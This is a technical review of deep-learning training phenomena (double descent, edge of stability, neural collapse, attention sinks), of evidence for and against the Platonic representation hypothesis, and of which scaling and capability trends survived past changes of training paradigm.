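In double descent, test error falls and then rises as a model grows, as in the textbook picture of overfitting, but then falls again. Test error peaks when the model has barely enough capacity to fit its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues documented this pattern in deep networks in 2019.

In linear regression, when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, usually only one solution fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce every error in the labels. Fitting multiplies the noise along each direction of the data by 1/σ, where σ is the singular value for that direction. The smallest σ is close to zero in this case, so noise along that direction produces large weights. With more parameters, many solutions fit, including some with much smaller weights.

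An L2 penalty of strength λ replaces the factor 1/σ with

σ/(σ² + λ)

which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). If σ is 0.01, for instance, ordinary regression amplifies the noise 100 times, but a penalty of 0.01 reduces the factor to about 1. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved for certain linear regressions that with the best L2 penalty at each size, test performance never gets worse as the model or the dataset grows. In neural networks, tuned regularization also reduced double descent in their experiments.

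Weight decay can also produce a peak in test error. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) varied only the strength of regularization and found that test error was worse at intermediate values than at lower or higher ones. The peak was clear in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and weaker in one trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise, so label noise strengthens double descent but is not always necessary for it.

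The double descent peak also depends on training time. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) found that the peak shrinks or disappears when optimization has not converged, and returns with longer training, because optimization is slowest at the model size where the peak occurs.

Scaling laws describe the best loss after tuning at each size, so a well-tuned study should find little or no peak, even if a study with one fixed weight decay finds a large one. The peak should also be absent in language models trained for a single pass over their data, because their training stops far from a perfect fit.

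### The edge of stability

Gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. For a single weight θ with loss ½sθ², where s is the curvature, one step gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηsθ(t) = (1 − ηs)θ(t)

so θ grows without limit once s exceeds 2/η. In a network, the corresponding curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian).

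Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that when networks are trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises to this limit of about 2/η and then hovers around it. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), for example, a three-layer network trained with a learning rate of 0.5 settled at a sharpness near 4. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Training does not diverge, because a network's loss is not exactly quadratic. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Damian and colleagues proved that cubic terms in the loss push the sharpness back down near the limit.

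Momentum raises the threshold. When a weight overshoots back and forth, successive gradients have opposite signs, and averaging them cancels most of the movement. With averaging constant β1, the remaining oscillation is (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) times as large, so the threshold becomes

(2/η) × (1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

With Adam, the threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after the optimizer's rescaling. With the usual β1 of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that the preconditioned sharpness settled at that value at every learning rate tested. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the ordinary sharpness can meanwhile keep rising.

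Sharpness does not always settle near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) notes that it often stays much further away in two-layer networks. Phase diagrams cited in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) show that width, initialization and warmup also influence whether training reaches the edge of stability. The original results hold mainly for very large batches, as *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) points out. For small batches, Andreyev and Beneventano, cited in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), found a similar limit for the curvature along the gradients of individual batches.

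The idea that training settles where its steps are barely stable has held for several optimizers, but researchers had to work out the right measure of curvature for each. *The Road Taken* (2026) calculated a ratio that should equal 1 at the edge of stability and found values from 0.79 to 21.07 across optimizers and learning rates. A revised formula removed most of the differences. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites small experiments in which a simplified version of Muon kept a redefined sharpness near 2/η.

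### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier may map all the training examples of a class to nearly the same point in its last layer, which is called neural collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that this depends on whether weight decay is coupled, as in Adam, or decoupled, as in AdamW. The researchers kept the total decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from one form to the other. Fully coupled decay produced neural collapse, but fully decoupled decay did not. Validation accuracy was similar throughout, so collapse cannot explain these classifiers' accuracy.

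The same paper proves that an optimizer using only the sign of each gradient entry cannot reach neural collapse with decoupled decay, because it violates a condition necessary for collapse. With coupled decay, it can meet that condition. The reason may be that the two forms of decay lead to different endpoints. If training with coupled decay converges, the gradient of the loss cancels λW, as it must at a minimum of the loss plus an L2 penalty. With AdamW, the endpoint instead has a bounded L∞ norm, according to Xie and Li's result.

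When collapse does occur, the network's feature norm may predict when it begins. Truong and colleagues cite work by Rupa in which collapse began at nearly the same norm under different training conditions. The conditions changed only how quickly the network reached that norm.

### Attention sinks and extreme activations

Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it has little to do with the text. This pattern is called an attention sink. Some of the models' activations (internal values) also become extremely large, which makes the models harder to run with low-precision numbers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found such outliers in every model examined, but their pattern depended on the activation function and the design of the feed-forward layers.

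Sinks are usually explained by softmax, which makes the attention weights of each head (one of several parallel attention units) add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to some token, and the first token is always available. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that multiplies the head's output by values computed from the current input, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink.

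*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarizes the results for a 15-billion-parameter model. With a separate gate for each head, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. With a gate score shared by all heads, activations also fell, but 30.1% of attention still went to the first token, so attention sinks can persist without extreme activations.

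Further experiments support this explanation of sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates that responded to the model's current state eliminated sinks, but fixed gates and gates based only on position or token identity did not. Replacing softmax with a function that can return zero also removes sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) connects sinks to extreme activations through the gradient. Gradients from many later tokens pass back through the first token, and earlier work suggests that this concentration produces the extreme activations during training. A gate weakens these gradients, even if the attention pattern stays the same.

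The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) names the Adam optimizer as a primary source of extreme activations, because its separate rescaling of each weight can favor individual coordinates of the network's internal vectors. The Muon optimizer alone did not remove enough of these outliers, but combining it with changes to normalization and the embeddings produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model without extreme activations after 1 trillion training tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that weight decay can make outliers worse. Over long training runs, it aligns two weight matrices in a common type of feed-forward layer, and the layer's outputs then grow with the square of its input.

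*Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) found that clipped softmax, an early method for removing outliers, made models worse at full precision when they transferred to new tasks or processed texts of a different length. Gating seems to avoid at least the problem with text length. On a long-context benchmark with 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that the evidence doesn't cover the architectures or text lengths of the newest deployed models.

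### Which phenomena follow a rule

The phenomena with usable rules mostly depend on numerical settings, such as the learning rate. Neural collapse and attention sinks depend more on which design people choose, and no known formula predicts whether they will appear under a new design.

| Phenomenon | Settings that favor it | Settings that remove or weaken it | Rule that carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
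| Grokking | Little data, large initial weights, weak decay | More data, smaller initial weights, no gradient along the weights; excessive decay prevents generalization altogether | Where decay sets the delay, it is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ); the constant depends on the optimizer |
| Double descent | Noisy labels, weak regularization, long training | Tuned weight decay, short training | The peak lies where the model can barely fit its data |
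| Edge of stability | Large batches, deep networks | Shallow networks; small batches change the relevant curvature | Sharpness settles near 2/η, after adjusting for momentum and preconditioning |
| Neural collapse | Coupled weight decay | Decoupled weight decay | None for whether it occurs |
| Attention sinks | Softmax attention without a gate | Input-dependent gates, attention weights that can all be zero | None |
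| Extreme activations | Adam, ungated attention | Gates, or Muon with changed normalization and embeddings | None |

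## Whether different recipes learn the same representations

Besides studying patterns inside a single network, such as neural collapse and attention sinks, researchers compare networks to find out whether different recipes lead to the same internal organization. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, capable networks are converging on one representation of the world, whatever their architecture, objective or data. If that is right, findings about one network's internals would often apply to networks trained with unfamiliar recipes.

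### Measuring similarity

A representation assigns a list of numbers to each input, usually the activations of one layer. To compare two networks' representations, researchers check whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. Comparing the two networks' lists entry by entry makes little sense, because the layers may differ in size and the seventh unit of one has no particular connection to the seventh unit of the other.

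In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and shift each column so that its average is zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other.

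The mutual nearest-neighbor score uses less information. For each input i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k inputs most similar to it in networks A and B. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose that each network has a single unit, which places six inputs on a line:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
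| Cat | −6 | −6 |
| Dog | −4 | −4 |
| Car | −1 | 4 |
| Truck | 1 | 6 |
| Rose | 4 | −1 |
| Tulip | 6 | 1 |

Both networks keep the three pairs together, but the vehicles and flowers have swapped positions. XᵀY is 56 and both XᵀX and YᵀY are 106, so CKA is 56²/106² = 0.28. The nearest-neighbor score is a perfect 1 with k = 1 and 0.5 with k = 2. So whether the networks count as similar depends on the measure and on k.

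Even unrelated networks get positive scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance value of the nearest-neighbor score is k/(n − 1) with k neighbors and n inputs, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs. For CKA, the chance value grows with the width of the layers, because wide layers allow more accidental correlations. If both layers have d units with random activations, the chance value is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for 192 units and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer than d directions, which lowers the chance value, but CKA still makes wider networks look more alike than they are.

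Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper networks offer more pairs from which to pick a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Find the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
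3. Take the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative.

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

### The claim and its three proposed causes

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) converge to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same underlying events.

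The best-known experiment by Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Vision transformers processed the pictures, and language models processed the captions. The researchers then measured how many of a picture's 10 nearest neighbors in a vision model matched its caption's 10 nearest neighbors in a language model. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the 10 neighbors matched, compared with 0.1 of 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or major differences that still need an explanation.

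They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Suppose that a network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. With enough capacity and data, the inner product of their feature vectors becomes

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same inner products. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and the proof does not cover that case. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the agreement increased.

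"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence in real networks. The most direct is shared tasks. Each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for networks that solve many tasks. The second is capacity, since large networks can come closer to the best representation, if one exists. The third is simplicity bias, which leads networks to the simplest of the remaining solutions.

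All three depend on the recipe to some extent. The loss and the data determine the tasks. Capacity makes networks more alike only if their objectives have similar optima and their optimizers can find those optima. Simplicity bias varies with architecture and regularization, and the experiments with SGD, Adam and Muon showed that it also varies with the optimizer.

Simplicity bias also matters most for the hypothesis, because tasks and capacity mainly restrict which function a network computes, and many internal arrangements can compute the same function. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with the same outputs on the training data could have different representations, and they suggest that simplicity bias might prevent this.

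### Translating embeddings without paired data

If two networks organize text in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match their representations without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embeddings, which summarize a whole passage in one vector. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that carry vectors from each embedding model into a common space and out again. The training rewards translations that

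- look like genuine vectors of the target model to a second network trained to spot fakes,
- return to their starting point when translated back, and
- keep the similarities between passages.

The two embedding models processed separate sets of a million passages each, so no passage served as a bridge. In the test, the correct match had to be the closest of 8,192 candidates:

| Translation | Underlying models | Correct without translation | Correct with vec2vec | Correct with vec2vec, medical records |
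| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa to T5 | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | T5 to BERT | 0% | 93% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | T5 to BERT | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | BERT to BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows are strong evidence of a shared structure, because the translator could use only the arrangement of the vectors. The last row is weaker evidence, because its vectors already matched before translation, presumably since both models started from the same BERT weights.

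The medical column shows how well translators trained on Wikipedia questions and answers work on hospital records. When translating from GTR to E5, the correct record ranked 1,414th on average, which is better than chance (about 4,096th) but useless for identifying a record. Medical records resemble each other more than encyclopedia passages do, so the translators must make finer distinctions as well as transfer to a new subject.

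Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and modality. All the models they tested were transformers. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts for each pair of models.

### Better measurements of convergence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture-and-caption experiment with calibrated scores for 204 pairs of networks. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbor score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry.

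*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two scores differ in more than scale. The nearest-neighbor score ignores distances, while CKA depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each representation, it connects all inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that the two trees share. In the six-input example, the trees share three of five links. After calibration, this overlap also tended to increase with model capacity.

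However, the new measure partly overlaps with the old one, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, the three shared links are exactly the pairs of neighbors, although the overall order has changed.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its lengths d_A and d_B in the two networks agree:

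weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B|/τ)

The trend with capacity became flatter as τ decreased. With τ = 1, a link twice as long in one network as in the other still gets half weight, whereas with τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1% reduces the weight to 0.37. The flat trend at small τ therefore shows that distances do not match precisely, though they could still match approximately.

The small number of pictures is a more serious problem. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors of a car may be the ten other vehicles, so two networks can agree without making any fine distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbors among as many as 15 million pictures. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 (1.35 shared neighbors out of ten) to 0.008 (less than a tenth of one). When the number of neighbors was instead set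 to 1% of the collection, the score remained stable. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on details.

The link between alignment and capability also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment did not keep rising with capability among the recent models when they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The rise partly continued when they used benchmarks closer to text prediction, such as HellaSwag.

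Most of this criticism concerns agreement between images and text, and switching between them is a far bigger change than most new recipes would involve. Agreement within one modality held up much better, with pairs of networks scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same searches through 1 and 15 million items. One pair was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and the image half of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On ImageNet captions, six language models from different families ranked the distances between descriptions of the same class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These results support convergence across the recipes people currently use for the same kind of data.

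### The influence of architecture, objective and data

Some older results also suggest that the choice of data matters little. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still worked well with one simple trained layer between the two parts. This method, called model stitching, shows that the later layers can use information from the other network's early layers. But according to Koepke and colleagues, Smith and colleagues have since shown that networks can be functionally compatible even when their representations are misaligned.

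Other comparisons show clear effects of the recipe. In the experiment by Huh and colleagues, CLIP had the highest agreement with language models, but fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet pictures lowered that agreement. Fine-tuning changed both the objective and the data, so either could have caused the drop. Koepke and colleagues also cite two other studies. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment depends on how much information two modalities share, and Hadgi and colleagues found weaker alignment for networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes.

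Architecture can also have a recognizable effect on representations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three small tasks, such as producing a sine wave. The representations clustered by architecture under CKA and one other measure. Among language models, Mamba and Llama may share features, since they match closely on the curve from text loss to test loss even though Mamba is a state-space model, with a fixed-size memory instead of attention. The match doesn't establish this, however, because two networks can have the same losses with different representations.

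### The same picture from two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce identical outputs but were developed in very different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and returning a color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activity can also be plotted over all pixels, which makes the whole computation visible.

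The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights of the networks that produced them and gradually added units and connections. The process had no fixed target, and one line of pictures eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then used SGD to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture.

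The two skulls looked the same, but the networks represented them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and the network built the picture from only 24 distinct activity patterns. The SGD network used far more patterns and showed no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes in the SGD network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network handle the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They found the same contrast for two other pictures and in SGD networks that used only the common ReLU activation.

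These experiments do not show that SGD itself caused the difference. The evolved network also started small, people selected its ancestors, and it passed through many simpler pictures, with symmetry appearing long before the skull. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without human selection. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than the optimizer.

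The comparison is also not a direct counterexample to the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks that perform well on many tasks. A network can draw a single skull without learning what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues don't know whether training on many skulls would unify the two sides or only produce more patchwork with a lower loss. Their evidence from language models is suggestive at best. For example, GPT-3 added up office supplies correctly in three trials and animals incorrectly in three, but GPT-4 didn't make this mistake.

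Still, the skulls show that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and have different internals. Any argument for convergence therefore needs more than good performance. The usual candidate is simplicity bias, which depends on how the search proceeds.

### How diverse the compared recipes were

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed nearly the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huh and colleagues, images and text | Modality, objective, size | Transformers, gradient-based training, overlapping internet data |
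| Jha and colleagues, text embeddings | Training data, underlying model, size | Transformers, gradient-based training, type of objective |
| Kumar and colleagues, single pictures | Search method, fixed or open-ended goal, growth of the network | Final picture, final layout of the network |

The language models in the first row came from three families, one of which, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another, LLaMA. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data alone is reason to expect agreement on broad categories.

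Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, which teach a network to recognize two versions of the same image. Forty-nine of those ResNets shared one architecture and one loss but differed in their training data, which ranged from photographs to synthetic images. Networks trained on photographs probably solved more of the tasks, so some of the similarity among the capable models may come from similar training images.

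Agreement within such a set is good evidence that changes like those in the set, such as a different model size or web collection, leave much of the representation intact. It is little evidence about recipes that abandon gradient descent, grow the network without a fixed target or train on unfamiliar data. The only comparison in the table that involves such a recipe showed a large difference.

Even for ordinary networks, none of these comparisons isolates the optimizer. A direct test would train two networks with the standard recipe from different random seeds to measure the highest agreement expected, then train a third with Muon in place of AdamW and no other changes, stopping at the same loss. Muon is a good candidate because Ruan and colleagues found that it spreads activity over more directions than Adam does. The test would need calibrated scores and millions of inputs, since a comparison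 on a thousand inputs could find agreement on broad categories but miss differences in detail.

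## What survived earlier changes of paradigm

Researchers have replaced most of the training recipe more than once. They moved from classical statistical models to deep networks, and from supervised training, which needs labeled examples, to self-supervised training, which derives its targets from the raw data. More recently, they added reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning to pretraining. These changes were much larger than a switch of optimizer, so they are good evidence of which regularities outlast a recipe.

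| Change | Earlier regularity | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical models to deep networks | U-shaped test error | The form, but only for models too small to fit their data exactly |
| Classical models to deep networks | Power-law learning curves | The form, with smaller exponents |
| Classical models to deep networks | Line between accuracy on standard and shifted test sets | Form, slope and position, for many shifts |
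| Supervised to self-supervised training | Power-law learning curves | The form |
| Supervised to self-supervised training | Line between accuracy on standard and shifted test sets | Slope and position in some cases only |
| Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Power law in compute | The form, but only close to the ceiling |

### Test error and learning curves

The classical split of expected squared error on new data into bias (the error of a model too simple for the task), variance (the error from fitting accidents of the sample) and unavoidable noise is algebra, and it still holds. The mistake was to assume that variance keeps growing with the number of parameters. Because bias falls as parameters are added, that assumption gave the textbook U-shaped curve of test error against model size, which implied that networks with far more parameters than examples should fail badly. In double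 descent, test error instead rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows, and well-tuned regularization can reduce or remove the peak. Statisticians had seen variance grow mostly in models with too few parameters to reach the peak.

Learning curves, which plot error against the amount of data, fared better. In classical theory, the avoidable error of a model with a fixed number of parameters usually falls as n^(-1/2) or n^(-1), where n is the number of examples. Hestness and colleagues found that the error of deep networks also follows a power law, but with smaller exponents of 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the avoidable error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 1/2 and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07.

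Their tasks included speech recognition, which needs transcripts, and language modeling, where the training targets come from the text itself. The form of the law therefore holds for both supervised and self-supervised training. Nobody knows whether the exponents would carry over, because the task changes along with the method. Even within language modeling, Gundlach and colleagues found a higher compute exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. The recommended split of compute between model size and data also changed between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws.

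### Accuracy on shifted test sets

A classifier usually does worse on data that differ from its training data. Theory gave only loose limits on how much worse, so two models with equal accuracy on the standard test could in principle differ widely on a shifted one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked this with more than 3,000 models. They tested each model on new examples from its training distribution and on a shifted dataset, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Both axes used the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2). The models fell close to a straight line:

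Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ m Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + b

For example, if the slope m is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 95% accuracy on the standard test gets 87.5% on the shifted test, and a model with 99% gets 94.8%.

The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 99.6% among 219 ImageNet models. Logistic regression, nearest neighbors and kernel machines lay on the same line as convolutional networks and vision transformers. Changing a model's size, regularization, optimizer settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it. In this case, even the numerical values carried over from classical methods to deep networks.

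Some shifts broke the pattern. When detecting tumors in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most in the directions in which the images vary most. This agrees with their simplified theory, in which a line appears if the shift rescales the data's covariance evenly and disappears if the shift changes the covariance's shape. For models trained only on the task's own data, the pattern depended more on the shift than on the recipe.

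Pretraining on other data sometimes moved networks off the old line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on it for CIFAR-10 and for satellite images. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations they followed a different line, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning also mattered. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning formed another line, with a smaller drop on the shifted test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found something similar in language models, where changing the training data moved the curve relating text loss to test loss much more than changing the architecture did.

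### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning gives a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. A power law gave unstable fits, so they used an S-shaped curve:

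R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts on held-out problems. It starts at R0 and approaches a ceiling A. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

This form is closer to the old one than it looks. When C is much larger than Cmid, it simplifies to

A − R(C) ≈ (A − R0)(Cmid/C)^B

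The remaining gap to the ceiling therefore shrinks as a power of compute, as does the gap between pretraining loss and its floor, but the exponents are very different. In one set of runs B was about 2, which means that training reaches 99% of the total gain at ten times Cmid. With Chinchilla's compute exponent of about 0.15, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 29% of the reducible loss. Pass rates and losses are different quantities, so the exponents are not strictly comparable, but RL curves flatten over a much shorter range of compute.

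The ceiling also depends on the recipe. Calculating the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and repeated runs of the same recipe gave a margin of error of about 0.02. The loss function, batch size and maximum reasoning length also changed the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. But after Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings, undoing any single one barely changed the ceiling. Even undoing the precision fix made little difference in an 8-billion-parameter model. A setting's effect on the ceiling in one recipe therefore does not necessarily hold in another.

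Within one recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted its pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on other kinds of problems. They compared the S-curve with a simpler law, used in several 2026 studies, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model almost equally well. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while a run on mathematics and code leveled off, as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but not for coding or planning.

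In their theory, both formulas approximate the same training process over a limited range, so early data cannot settle the question. A fitted ceiling is unreliable until the curve has started to bend.

RL also weakened the link between success on the training task and success elsewhere. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Developers therefore cannot use mathematics scores to predict how RL has changed a model's other abilities. This result doesn't contradict the line for image classifiers, because the other tasks were new ones, not shifted versions of the training task.

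### Capability trends across the reasoning transition

Aggregate trends track the scores of the best models over time, regardless of the methods that produced them. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%.

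Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several explanations by how well each predicts later models. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before answering) and one for the rest. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was almost 5 points above the other. This jump may explain why the bend seems to come five months earlier, in April 2024, since a bent line without a jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level.

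Scores still followed a straight line after the transition, but the slope changed. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas the best model at that time scored 162.5. The error of almost 19 points is larger than the 11-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR calls this the model's time horizon. In the January 2026 table (METR, 2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold growth a year). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent values by up to about a quarter. Undoing an error of that size at the end of a two-year series lowers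 the final value by 20%, or a third of a doubling, so the 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days.

It is unknown whether that pace has continued. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are also mostly about software. The last model it added to its log, in May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Several findings suggest that the acceleration is narrower than the headline figures imply. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, although the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically for RL. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without writing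 out any reasoning. Their time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. The older kind of progress thus seems to have continued alongside the new kind, but more slowly.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. *General capability* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where equal differences in points need not mean equal differences in ability. The same models could show a larger or smaller acceleration on a different scale.

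### Whether trends outlast methods

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that forecasters should extrapolate current trends even if language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. In his view, laboratories have little reason to risk switching to a new paradigm while compute still yields results under the old one. If the old one stalls, they will try the alternatives they already have, and they can quickly scale up a successful one on their existing computers. He therefore expects a new paradigm to start wherever language models stop working, "going at the same rate".

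He also estimates the length of the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance of waiting more than another x years is then T/(T + x), so there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within T/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, so an advance of similar importance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. An advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years.

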